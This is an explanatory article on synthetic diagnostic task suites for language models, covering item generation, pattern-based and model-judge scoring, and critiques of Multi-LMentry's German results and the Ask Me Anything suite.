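# Synthetic diagnostic task suites for language models: testing question generation, answer selection and span extraction

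## What is a diagnostic task suite, and why build one?

A diagnostic task suite is a small set of simple, automatically scored tasks for language models. Each task tests one basic operation on text, such as turning a statement into a question, choosing from a list of options or copying a phrase out of a passage. Researchers use the scores to explain a model's behaviour, whereas they usually use large benchmarks to rank models. The approach dates back to at least 2015, when Weston, Bordes and colleagues modelled the twenty tasks in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* on software testing, in which programmers write a small test for each thing a program should do.

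### Basic terms

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It produces text by picking a token, adding it to the end and repeating. The text it starts from is called the prompt. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, using a very large body of writing, so it may well follow a quiz question with another. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained to carry out requests. Moroni, Aula-Blasco and colleagues (2025) chose instruction-tuned models for *Multi-LMentry*, a suite of elementary language tasks in nine languages, after base models in preliminary tests mostly continued the text instead of answering.

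Solved examples can show a model what kind of continuation the tester wants. A few-shot prompt puts some of them before the question, and a zero-shot prompt has none. In one Swedish test from *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (Hlavnova and Ruder, 2023), the book is under the sofa and the pen is on the shelf, and the model is asked where the pen is. The one-shot version puts a solved example about a pen and a telephone before this test.

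An item is a single test question with its input and, usually, a stored reference answer. Test builders often produce items from a template, a fixed wording with slots. Hlavnova and Ruder describe CheckList, a 2020 tool for testing language software, in which the user writes a template such as "{first_name} is {adj}" and lists values for each slot. The tool produces every combination, so ten names and ten adjectives yield a hundred sentences. The scorer is the rule or program that turns a model's output into a number.

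### One item, from prompt to score

An invented template might read: `In the sentence "{sentence}", which word comes right after the word "{word}"?` If the slots are filled with the sentence "The kettle was empty by noon" and the word "was", the reference answer is "empty". The tester sends the filled template to a model as a zero-shot prompt and passes the model's output to a scorer.

Two scorers are plausible here. Exact match gives 1 if the output equals the reference after light clean-up (lower case, no final full stop) and 0 otherwise. A looser rule gives 1 if the word "empty" appears anywhere in the output. Four possible outputs fare as follows:

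| Output | Exact match | "empty" anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Empty. | 1 | 1 |
| The word right after "was" is "empty". | 0 | 1 |
| noon | 0 | 0 |
| The kettle was empty by noon, and nobody had refilled it. | 0 | 1 |

A human reader would accept the top two outputs and reject the others, for a score of 50%. Exact match gives 25% because it rejects a correct answer written as a full sentence. The looser rule gives 75% because it accepts an output that merely continues the story. The output "noon" is wrong, but its form is valid because it is a single word from the sentence. Some suites score form and others score correctness, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which one was scored.

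### Suites and benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks from conferences between 2018 and 2024, and defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, the metric is exact match, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Diagnostic suites fit this definition, and several of the people who build them call them benchmarks, but they differ from other benchmarks in how people use the scores.

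GLUE, a 2018 collection of tests for English sentence understanding, contains both a benchmark and a diagnostic set. For the benchmark, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) averaged each system's scores on nine tasks and ranked systems by the result on a public leaderboard. They also wrote a separate set of 1,100 examples, tagged each one with the linguistic phenomena it contains (such as double negation), and offered this set "not as a benchmark, but as an analysis tool". They advised readers to use it to compare models, but not to compare one category of phenomena with another. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), systems matched or passed the estimated human score on the benchmark within about two years, and later work traced many of those results to shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without performing the operation the task is meant to test.

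An average also hides information needed to fix a model. Suppose one model scores 95% on choosing from options and 45% on writing questions, while another scores 70% on both. Both average 70%, but only the first has an obvious fault to fix.

The same problem arises inside a single question. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that one item in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, may require factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning at once, so a higher score doesn't show which ability improved. One alternative they take from educational testing is the cognitive diagnostic model, which lists the skills each item requires. In the strict version, a test-taker who has all the listed skills answers correctly except for an occasional slip, while one who lacks any of them has only some probability of answering correctly, through luck or a shortcut.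 Their example is 3 + 4 − 1, which requires addition and subtraction. A wrong answer could mean that the test-taker lacks either skill or both, or that they slipped. If an item requires only one skill, a wrong answer can only mean that the test-taker lacks that skill or slipped, and a right answer that they have it or made a lucky guess.

Simple tasks only approximate this ideal, since even the kettle question requires a model to understand the request and answer in the right form. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a particular output format that can itself be hard for models to produce, and they recommend testing formatting separately.

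*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) shows what a diagnostic suite can add to a single score. The team gave fifteen models, with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters, written arithmetic procedures that start from two numbers. Each step is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. They made the procedures harder by adding steps and by letting steps use results from further back, and also varied the size and type of the starting numbers and the mix of operations. The share of correct first answers fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. Accuracy dropped by about 24 percentage points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back, not just the latest ones. In many failures, the models gave no answer, answered too early or skipped steps, rather than miscalculating. A benchmark of word problems would have scored all of these as wrong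 answers.

Diagnostic suites have uses besides finding faults. Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Tasklets*, train small models on tasks of recall, sequence manipulation and state tracking to compare designs for a model's internal layers with little compute. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string and turning a singular into a plural, to trace what models learn in training. A further 38 tasks combine such operations, so the prerequisites of each are known exactly. Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Ask Me Anything*, built their eight tasks to find out why a new prompting method helped some models more than others.

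### Degrees of "synthetic"

Researchers call many of these tasks synthetic, but the tasks vary in how artificial they are. At one extreme, a program generates everything, including the facts. Weston and colleagues' bAbI tasks come from a simulation like an old text adventure game, in which characters walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. The program turns these events into sentences and tracks where everything is, so it can also compute the reference answer to "Where is the football?". Panda and colleagues' procedures are also at this extreme, and a separate program executes each one to obtain the answer.

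Templates filled from lists are less artificial, because a person writes the sentence and only the slots vary. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) puts pairs of numbers into a sentence that compares two people's ages. Moroni and colleagues fill their slots with words and short sentences, and one of their tasks closely resembles the kettle question. *SyntaxBench* (2026) has six tasks on the characters in a text, such as counting letters and recognising palindromes. Half the items use English and half use random strings. A model is unlikely to have seen the random strings before, so a gap in scores between the halves would suggest that familiarity with English words was helping.

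Items that people write by hand, based on real text, are the closest to ordinary language. Arora and colleagues labelled 50 of these for each task. For the GLUE diagnostic set, Wang and colleagues looked for sentences in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers that they could easily adapt to show a given phenomenon, and edited each one in two ways to make a pair.

Generating every item with a program gives the builder control. The supply of items is unlimited, the reference answers are right unless the program has a bug, and the builder can change one feature while holding the rest fixed. However, the language is narrow and repetitive. The bAbI suite has a vocabulary of some 150 words, and a typical task has about four characters, six places and three objects, so a model that has learned only to name a place will be right about one time in six. Hand-written items over real text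 are more varied, but they are slow to make, so there are few of them, and their reference answers depend on somebody's judgement. Artificial tasks are also common outside diagnostic work. Bean and colleagues found constructed tasks in 40.7% of the benchmarks they reviewed and complete real-world tasks in fewer than 10%. Language models had written at least some of the items in 31.2%.

### Three claims a score may support

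Suppose a model answers 96% of the word-after items correctly. People draw conclusions of very different strength from a result like that:

1. The model did this task in this format.
2. The model has the operation: it can find the word that follows another word.
3. The model will do well on larger tasks that need the operation, such as correcting a contract clause by clause.

The claim about the task stays close to the recorded results, but it extends slightly beyond them to untested items from the same template. Its reliability depends on how many items the tester used.

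The claim about the operation is about something nobody observes directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it successfully. A score records performance. Whether it is good evidence of competence is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure; only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence on the point for their own benchmark. Jo and Wilson write out what can come between the two. The observed score on item *i* is

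φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the model's real capability on the item, s(xᵢ) is a shift due to the wording, r(h) a shift due to settings such as the degree of randomness in picking tokens, g(c) a shift due to the surrounding context, and εᵢ random noise. More items will average out the noise. They will not average out the other terms if every item has the same wording, settings and context, and a question in a benchmark usually has just one wording.

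A high score can also fit more than one description of what the model did. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, takes this point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that the same observations always support rival generalisations. If every sentence in the word-after task has an adjective right after "was", a model that finds the next word and a model that finds the nearest adjective will get identical scores. Adding a thousand more sentences of that kind would not distinguish the two models, but adding one where "was" is followed by a different kind of word, such as "The kettle was by noon quite empty", would.

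The claim about larger tasks needs its own evidence. Reynolds's main argument is that evidence for the weaker claims is not enough, because someone can have good grounds for each of two steps in an inference without having good grounds for the two in sequence. For example, one study might find that word-after scores reflect a general ability to locate words in short sentences, and another that models good at locating words in long contracts make fewer editing errors. Both may be right, but together they do not connect the word-after score to contract editing, because no one has shown that locating words in short sentences carries over to long contracts.

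Panda and colleagues' figures show that simple extrapolation can be badly wrong even when the larger task only repeats the smaller one. The models, which differ greatly in strength, averaged 63% at 5 steps and about 20% at 95. Using the 5-step score to predict the 95-step score would have given an estimate three times too high. Assuming that each step fails independently, at the rate of about 9% that would produce 63% over five steps, would have given an estimate far too low, at one success in roughly 6,500 attempts.

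The people who build suites disagree about what the results show. Weston and colleagues wanted success or failure on any one task to give unequivocal feedback about a system's capabilities. They postulated that doing well on all twenty tasks is a prerequisite for full understanding of text, though a system could meet that prerequisite and still not fully understand text. Talmor and colleagues were willing to infer that a model had a skill if it succeeded, but not that it lacked the skill if it failed, because the wording of the test might have caused the failure. Wang and colleagues did not expect scores on the GLUE diagnostic set to reflect how well a model would do in applications.

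## How are the items generated and scored without human judges?

People who build diagnostic suites usually choose an operation, write templates for it, fill the slots, and store either a reference answer or a rule that any correct answer must satisfy. Then they write a scorer, compare its scores with those of human markers, and have people try some items to check that the task is as easy as it looks. Multi-LMentry is a useful example because Moroni and colleagues published the English templates and the results for every task. They rebuilt LMentry, an English-only suite from 2023, in English, Basque, Brazilian Portuguese, Catalan, Galician, German, Italian, Korean and Spanish.

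### From an operation to 956,244 items

The suite has 25 tasks, such as picking the longer of two words, writing a sentence that contains "cats" and naming the first letter of "apples". A few tasks are missing in some languages. Basque, for example, has too few homophones for a homophone task. Each task had to be easy for a native speaker, short, free of specialist knowledge and simple for a program to score.

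Every task has three templates. For comparing numbers, one template is "Which number is bigger, n1 or n2?", another puts the numbers first, and the third is an instruction to write the bigger number. The team translated the templates by hand but generated new data for each language, because two words that differ in length in English may be equally long in Italian.

Constraints on the slots ensure that each item has exactly one right answer. The numbers lie between 10 and 999 and are never equal. In the word-length tasks, the two words always differ in length, and neither repeats a letter. This rules out words like "ball", because someone who counted only the different letters would get three. Most tasks have 3,000 items per language, but a task whose only slot is a letter has only 78, from 26 letters and three templates. The suite has 956,244 items across all nine languages, including easier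 and harder versions of several tasks.

Language models can also write items, so the builder doesn't need templates. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) divided documents into sections and had a model choose topics in each section and write a question on each. Model rankings on these questions were nearly the same as on human-written ones (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order). The accuracies matched less closely, with a correlation of 0.74.

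Items written this way need more checking than filled templates. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used several models to write 16,669 questions and discarded those that failed a series of automatic checks. The six models that wrote questions on every subject had between 3.5% and 14.1% of their questions discarded. Automatic checks also miss some bad questions. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) used models to turn school curricula and textbooks into questions about Kiswahili and English. Human experts then read the 150 Kiswahili questions that had survived automatic checking and selection, and dropped 15. Most of those dropped by the first expert were duplicates, and some gave away their own answers.

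### Setting the difficulty

A builder can make a template task harder by changing what goes into the slots. In Multi-LMentry, one version of the longer-word task uses pairs that differ in length by at least three letters, and another uses pairs that differ by exactly one. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, scored 99.5% on the first and 81.2% on the second in English. When it had to put two words in alphabetical order, it scored 99.4% if their first letters were at least 13 places apart in the alphabet, 95.9% if the letters were neighbours and 78.4% if they were the same. Only pairs with the same first letter require a comparison of later letters, so the extra errors may come from that step.

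Some changes to an item alter its correct answer as well as its difficulty. One task lists five words and asks whether any of them belongs to a category, such as vehicles. Phi-4 scored 100% when none did, 53.1% when one did and 93.8% when two did. Occiglot-7b-eu5 scored 100%, 0.8% and 16.4% on the same three versions, as a model would if it answered "no" nearly every time.

Test designers can also vary the number of steps, as Panda and colleagues did with arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Zheng and colleagues asked the models that wrote their questions to label each one on a five-level scale, from recall or a single step up to several steps and concepts. These labels reflect only the intended difficulty, so the team also measured difficulty as the share of a panel of models that answered correctly.

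Removing easy questions can also make a test harder. Lelièvre and colleagues tried 307 Kiswahili questions on ten models and removed the 85 that all ten answered correctly, along with 72 others. They also removed 217 of 377 English questions because every model answered them correctly. The remaining questions separate models better, but they also lower the scores, so a score of 70% on such a set does not mean that a model knows 70% of the material.

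### From an output to a mark

Some tasks, such as picking the larger of 147 and 246, have a single reference answer (246). Others, such as writing a sentence that contains "cats", have unlimited right answers, so the builder stores a rule for checking them. In both cases, the scorer has to find the answer in the model's output.

Multi-LMentry scores answers with regular expressions, which are patterns that each describe a set of strings. For example, the invented pattern `(bigger|larger) number is 246` matches "The bigger number is 246" and "The larger number is 246", but not "246 is bigger than 147", which needs a second pattern. Moroni and colleagues wrote about ten patterns per task, separately for each language. Models can phrase their answers freely, but a correct answer scores zero if no pattern matches its phrasing.

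To find out how often this happens, the team compared the patterns' results with human judgments on 1,000 random outputs per task in English and in Basque. The two agreed on 90.8% of outputs in English and 81.4% in Basque.

Raw agreement can be flattering. If two markers each accept 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

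κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each marker accepts an answer. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 in English and 0.54 in Basque, so agreement for the Basque patterns was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much the patterns underscored the outputs. Agreement of 81.4% and kappa of 0.54 imply a pₑ of about 60%. If the patterns accepted 23% of the sampled Basque outputs, the models' average accuracy in that language, then the human markers must have accepted about 32%.

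Agreement also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In Basque, it was 93% for finding the word after a given word, about 50% for writing a sentence that starts or ends with a given word, and 39% for writing a sentence that contains one. Two markers choosing between correct and incorrect at random would agree half the time. Part of the reason could be that Basque attaches case endings to nouns, so a correct sentence may contain the requested word in a longer form.

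### Accuracy, robustness and people's scores

Moroni and colleagues tested 18 models of 360 million to 14 billion parameters with zero-shot prompts. The suite's headline score multiplies accuracy by robustness, a measure of how steady the accuracy is when something changes that should not matter. On a single task, robustness is 100 minus the largest gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between any two versions. There are four kinds:

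- Argument order compares items whose right answer comes first with items whose right answer comes second.
- Argument content compares versions such as large and small differences in word length.
- Template robustness compares the three wordings.
- Adjacent-task robustness compares similar tasks, such as picking the longer word and picking the shorter one.

The overall figure is the average of the four. Phi-4 had the best English accuracy, 89.2%, and a robustness of 87.7, which gives a score of 78.2. Robustness means little without accuracy, because a model that gets everything wrong is also perfectly consistent. For example, SmolLM2-360M, a very small model trained on English, had a robustness of 96.6 in Basque but an accuracy of 5.2%.

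The models' average accuracy was 59.9% in English and 20.7% in German, the lowest of the nine languages. Native speakers of each language were nearly perfect on 20 items per task, and three Spanish speakers with beginner's Basque answered 188 of 195 Basque items correctly (96%). The best model in Basque, which its developers had adapted to the language, reached 62.4%. That comparison is fair only if the learners' and the model's answers were scored the same way. If people marked the learners' answers, part of the gap comes from the patterns used to score the model. The results also cover only small models from 2025, with no more than 14 billion parameters, and none that reason step by step before answering.

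### Is German really so hard?

Moroni and colleagues suggest that German is difficult because of its complex word forms, compound words and flexible word order. However, they compared the scorer with human markers only in English and Basque, and the results for single tasks fit their explanation badly. Phi-4's accuracy shows the problem:

| Task | English | German | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
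| First letter of a word | 100% | 0% | – |
| First word of a sentence | 100% | 0.8% | – |
| Smaller of two numbers | 100% | 0.07% | 50% |
| Bigger of two numbers | 100% | 59.8% | 50% |
| Least associated of five words | 99.7% | 0% | 20% |
| Sentence without a given word | 99.3% | 90.9% | – |

Compound words and word order don't affect which of two numbers is smaller. A model that guessed would be right half the time, so a score near zero suggests that the scorer was rejecting right answers. The word-association results also suggest this, since all 18 models scored below 10% on both tasks in German, where guessing would give 20%.

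Qwen2.5-14B got 2,000 of 3,000 items right (66.67%) when picking the bigger number in German. It would get this result if every item from two templates scored 1 and every item from the third scored 0. That would be the largest possible gap in template robustness, but the model's overall robustness in German is an unremarkable 81.0 because that figure averages over many tasks.

ANITA, an Italian adaptation of Llama-3.1-8B, had the best German accuracy of all the models, 42.6%, against 19.3% for the original Llama. On finding the word after a given German word, ANITA scored 59.5% and the original scored 0%. Training on Italian could easily have changed how the model phrases its answers, and so how often the patterns matched them. It is unlikely to have taught the model that much German.

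Some of the Korean patterns seem too loose. SmolLM2-360M picked the longer of two Korean words 99.6% of the time and the shorter one 99.7%, compared with 44.6% and 35.0% in English. A rule that accepts any output containing the right word would produce such figures if the model repeated both words. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a similarly loose checker for mathematics, which accepted the right number anywhere before the final answer, passed 83% of the wrong answers in a set built to probe it, while a strict checker passed none. Other Korean patterns look too strict. Phi-4 scored 0% on writing a Korean sentence that lacks a given word, although almost any sentence would meet that requirement. All 18 models scored 0% on writing a word that starts with a given letter.

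Two of the accuracies for Brazilian Portuguese are above 100%, at 102.56% and 103.85%. Dividing 80 and 81 correct answers by 78 gives these values, but the task has 81 items.

The 20.7% figure probably reflects the patterns at least as much as the models, though only reading the German outputs could settle this, and the ranking of languages is not safe to use. Mistakes of this kind are easy to make. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in the checkers for a set of programming tasks, and 24 of these faults caused correct work to be rejected. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

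### Patterns or a model as judge?

The main alternative is to show another language model the item, the reference answer and the output, and ask whether the output is correct. Moroni and colleagues rejected this partly because of the price, since patterns cost almost nothing to run. They estimated that judging ten models in all nine languages with OpenAI's o1-mini would cost about $5,000, or a twentieth of a cent for each of the 9.6 million outputs, and every new model would add to the total.

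Model judges handle unexpected phrasing better than pattern matching does. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 36 models on 15 tasks, asking each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. It used a large model to decide which answers were correct, and that model agreed with human markers on 97.5% of 3,212 answers. Pattern matching sometimes found no answer. Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 percentage points in mathematics, 29.0 of them because it ignored the requested format. In other cases, pattern matching found the answer but failed to match it to the reference. Qwen-3 32B followed the format almost perfectly on multiple-choice questions, but still lost 23.8 points and fell 18 places in the ranking.

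The team then trained a small judge, with 210 million parameters, on about a million labelled answers. The table gives the share of verdicts that each method got right:

| Task type | Patterns | Patterns, with the judge if none matches | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Extraction from a text | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

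Using the judge only as a fallback helps little, because answers that the patterns found and wrongly rejected never reach it. A weak judge can also be less accurate than patterns. On answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, an untrained model with 600 million parameters gave the right verdict only 50.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for patterns and 98.6% for a 14-billion-parameter judge.

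These patterns all relied on one answer format, so the comparison may be unfair to a suite with ten patterns per task. Careful extraction can be very accurate. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a researcher checked a program that extracts answers from replies, focusing on those it had marked wrong or unreadable, and disagreed with it on 17 of 1,280. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared both methods with 1,200 human annotations and chose a model as judge.

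Good model judges agree with people about as often as Multi-LMentry's English patterns do. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol matched human markers on 90.1% to 93.4% of answers, with a kappa between 0.82 and 0.88, though on a different kind of question. But judges make more mistakes on some answers than on others. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, which inflates a strong model's score. Each judge also rejected at least a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the reference. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers, cites a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

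A model judge might not have made the comparison between languages fair either. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that model-based scorers, tested on the same material in 23 languages, tended to give higher scores in languages with less training text. A judge with that bias could make Basque look easier than it is, whereas strict patterns make it look harder.

Several recent projects combine automatic checks with model judges. Zheng and colleagues used exact, numerical or symbolic checks wherever they could and left about 22% of responses to a judge. Lelièvre and colleagues used six patterns to score multiple-choice answers and a majority vote of three judges from different companies to score short answers. They found no meaningful sign that the judges favoured models from their own company. They also required the judges to give written reasons, which helped them notice correct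 answers missing from the reference lists.

When a reply matched none of the six patterns, a single judge read it. In the Kiswahili test, this happened with 34 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 135 replies. The model got 79 of the other 101 right (78.2%), and 110 of all 135 (81.5%) once the judge had read the rest. Counting the unmatched replies as wrong would have given it 58.5%. Leaving them out can also inflate a weak model's score. Qwen3-1.7B scored 53.6% on the English replies that the patterns could score and 48.9% on all of them.

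## What did the Ask Me Anything suite test, and what did it find?

The Ask Me Anything suite has 400 items, far fewer than the nearly one million in Multi-LMentry, which covers elementary language skills broadly. Arora and colleagues wrote the suite in 2022 solely to find out why their prompting method raised the scores of some language models much more than others. The tasks imitate the steps of that method.

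### How the method works

Ask Me Anything is a prompting method that needs no further training. Benchmark prompts at the time often gave the model a passage and a claim, and told it to output "True" or "False". Arora and colleagues got better results with open questions, so they had the model rewrite each input as a question and then answer it.

One of their examples is about a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of styrofoam". The benchmark asks whether "it" refers to the table. The chain of prompts runs as follows:

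1. The model copies out the phrase with the pronoun: "it was made of styrofoam".
2. It rewrites the phrase as a question: "What was made of styrofoam?"
3. It reads the original sentence again and answers the question, ideally with "the table".
4. The answer becomes one of the permitted labels, in this case "yes".

The last step is harder when the labels are unusual. DBPedia, a benchmark of short encyclopedia entries, has 14 categories, such as "written work" and "mean of transportation". The model first summarises the entry, for instance as being about a journal, and then, given another prompt, picks the category that fits a journal. Every prompt opens with a few solved examples that stay the same across inputs, so nobody has to write a new prompt for each item.

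Arora and colleagues ran three to six chains on each input, with different solved examples and styles of question, and combined the answers. A majority vote gives every chain equal weight, but some chains are more accurate than others, and chains often make the same mistakes. They therefore used weak supervision, which uses the chains' answers to unlabelled inputs to estimate how accurate each chain is and which chains make the same mistakes. They tested it on RTE, a test of whether one text implies another, with GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter base model. The five chains averaged 61.4%, a majority vote reached 66.0% and weak supervision reached 75.1%. Weak supervision scored 65.1% when it didn't model the shared mistakes, so modelling them accounted for all of the improvement over the majority vote.

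### A gain of 10.2 points

The baseline was a few-shot prompt with three solved examples in the benchmark's usual format. Across seven benchmarks and 14 models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters, Ask Me Anything scored 10.2 percentage points higher on average. This figure is for single chains, so it excludes any benefit from combining them. With chains combined, GPT-J-6B beat the published few-shot scores of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 15 of 20 benchmarks. All these models date from 2022 or earlier.

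The gain varied widely between benchmarks. With single chains, GPT-J-6B improved on 15 of the 20, got worse on four and stayed level on one. Its largest improvement was on CommitmentBank, from 25.0% to 83.3%. In this benchmark, the model reads a short text and decides whether a claim is true, false or neither. Random guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so the baseline prompt did worse than guessing, and part of the gain came from dropping it. The test set also has only 56 items.

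The average gain also varied by model family. It was 11.0 points for both GPT-Neo (which includes GPT-J-6B) and BLOOM, and 11.9 for OPT, but only 2.9 for T0.

### The eight tasks

The suite covers four operations with eight tasks of 50 hand-labelled items each.

| Operation | Task | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Question generation | Turn a statement into a yes/no question | ROUGE |
| Question generation | Turn a statement into a "who", "what" or similar question | ROUGE |
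| Question generation | Turn a statement with a placeholder into a question about the placeholder | ROUGE |
| Answer selection | Choose a category from a list | Correct if the output is any listed option |
| Answer selection | Choose an ending for a sentence about a passage | Correct if the output is any listed option |
| Answer generation | List alternative endings for a sentence | Correct if the output has two alternatives |
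| Extraction | Copy one detail from a short biography | Token F1 |
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that mentions a given name | Token F1 |

ROUGE is a family of scores based on how many words or word sequences an output shares with a reference. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of output words found in the reference and the share of reference words found in the output. In the paper, Arora and colleagues don't specify which ROUGE score they used, and the choice can change a question's score. Their released code has a separate folder for the diagnostic tasks and is a good starting point for anyone who wants to repeat the test.

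For answer selection and answer generation, the rules check only that the output has a valid form, so three of the eight tasks do not measure correctness.

The answer-generation task is the strangest of these. In the published item, the model has to list different ways to finish a sentence about what Barack Obama believes. The prompt supplies one ending, that the best novel is Harry Potter. The sample output adds two more, that the worst book is Harry Potter and that the United States is great. The scorer marks an output correct if it contains two candidate answers, regardless of their content.

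Suppose an item begins "The museum closes on". Under this rule, an output listing "Mondays" and "public holidays" is correct, as is one listing "purple" and "seventeen", but one listing only "Mondays" is wrong. The prompt specifies unique alternatives, but the published rule has no condition about repeats, so it is unclear whether listing "Mondays" twice would pass.

A loose rule is understandable here because no stored list could include every way to end a sentence. It may also suit the method, since some chains use multiple-choice questions, and a model that has to supply the choices itself must first produce more than one. But a score from this rule mostly reflects whether the model continues a list. A base model might do this easily without understanding the sentence, while a model that tends to give one short answer might fail even if it could produce good alternatives.

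The published items also overlap with the method's prompts. The sample item for yes/no questions, about a father and son who went camping, is a solved example in the prompts for RTE, CommitmentBank and three other benchmarks. The sample items for placeholder questions and for choosing a category are also solved examples. If the other items are similar, the suite measures how well a model performs on this method's prompts more than how well it rewrites or selects in general. That is reasonable for a suite meant to explain the method, but it makes a link between the diagnostic scores and the gain less surprising.

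### Four groups of models

Arora and colleagues sorted the models into four groups. One contained only T0, which has 3 billion parameters. The other three contained GPT-style base models from the GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT families, with under 1 billion, about 1 billion, and 6 to 7 billion parameters respectively. The team then averaged each group's scores on each operation and ranked the groups by their gain from the method.

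Overall, groups with higher diagnostic scores gained more. The models with 6 to 7 billion parameters gained the most and T0 gained the least. T0 also did poorly on the generative tasks, which Arora and colleagues took as a sign that generating text and questions is important to the method.

The explanation is plausible, because a chain that starts with a bad question will probably end with a bad answer. The team's error analysis of GPT-J-6B found failures of question generation, extraction and selection in the benchmarks themselves. The model struggled to turn long or complex statements into questions, and to find the right phrase in passages of more than six sentences. It also produced labels that were not on the list, such as "automobile" for an entry that belonged under "mean of transportation". Other errors were of kinds the suite doesn't cover, particularly missing knowledge. When asked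 for the dog's name in *Tom and Jerry*, GPT-J-6B answered "Fido" instead of "Spike".

### Size, training or the operations?

The comparison between groups is much weaker evidence than the error analysis because it has only four data points, which summarise ten models, going by the paper's list. If diagnostic scores had nothing to do with the gain, the two rankings of the four groups would still agree perfectly by chance one time in 24.

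Even that figure is too generous, because three of the groups differ mainly in size, and larger models of the same kind tend to do better at most things. A spelling or arithmetic test might well have put these three groups in the same order, so their scores can't show whether the four operations matter more to the method than any other ability that improves with size.

T0 is the exception, since it is larger than the models in two of the GPT-style groups but gained less than either group. Its result is the only one in the comparison that size can't explain, and T0 differs from the other models in more than its diagnostic scores. According to *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zeroshot Task Generalization*, which introduced T0, its developers started with an encoder-decoder model, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output, and trained it further on a large collection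 of tasks, each worded in several ways, so that it could carry out new tasks zero-shot.

Arora and colleagues suggest that this training may have damaged T0's ability to learn from solved examples in a prompt. Every chain relies on such examples, so T0 could have gained little even if it could write questions perfectly. The same weakness could have lowered its diagnostic scores if those prompts also included solved examples. The published items show only an instruction and an input. If T0 received nothing else, this weakness is less likely to explain its low scores, because its developers trained it to follow instructions without solved examples.

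T0 may even have been trained to write questions. A public collection of training prompts on Hugging Face, from the same project as T0, includes several templates with "generate_question" in their names. If T0 was trained on these, its trouble with the diagnostic items may have come from the items' wording or format.

A high baseline probably doesn't explain why T0 improved so little. Its gain of 2.9 points was a relative gain of 8.3%, which implies a baseline of about 35% if both figures come from the same averages. The same calculation gives 45% to 52% for the other families. T0 also improved when Arora and colleagues used prompts closer to its training. On four benchmarks, ten zero-shot prompts averaged 56.5%, and combining their answers by weak supervision raised this to 62.6%. Combining the answers from the Ask Me Anything chains gave 56.8%. So combining answers could help T0, but these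 chains did not suit it. The results don't show whether the problem lay in writing the questions, answering them or using the solved examples.

Some of the gain may be unrelated to the four operations. On SST2, a benchmark of positive and negative film reviews, GPT-J-6B scored 64.9% with the few-shot prompt and 94.5% with single chains. Yet the published prompts for the two methods give the same instruction, and neither turns the review into a question. They differ in their solved examples, with two negative reviews and one positive in the few-shot prompt and two of each in the Ask Me Anything prompt. If the published prompts are typical, better examples produced the gain of almost 30 points, and a model's score for question generation would not help explain it.

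### Stronger tests of the explanation

One useful test would be to apply the same method to models with more than 7 billion parameters, which the four groups leave out. Arora and colleagues found that the gain rose with model size and then levelled off. If the operations drive the gain, diagnostic scores should level off at about the same size. Scores that kept rising while the gain stayed flat would count against that explanation.

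The benchmarks also differ in the steps they use. The published chain for RTE rewrites a statement as a question before answering it, but the chain for BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions, skips this step because its inputs are already questions. A model's question-generation score should therefore predict its gain on RTE better than its gain on BoolQ. Differences in size or general ability would not obviously produce that pattern. Comparing individual models would also use more of the data than comparing four averages.

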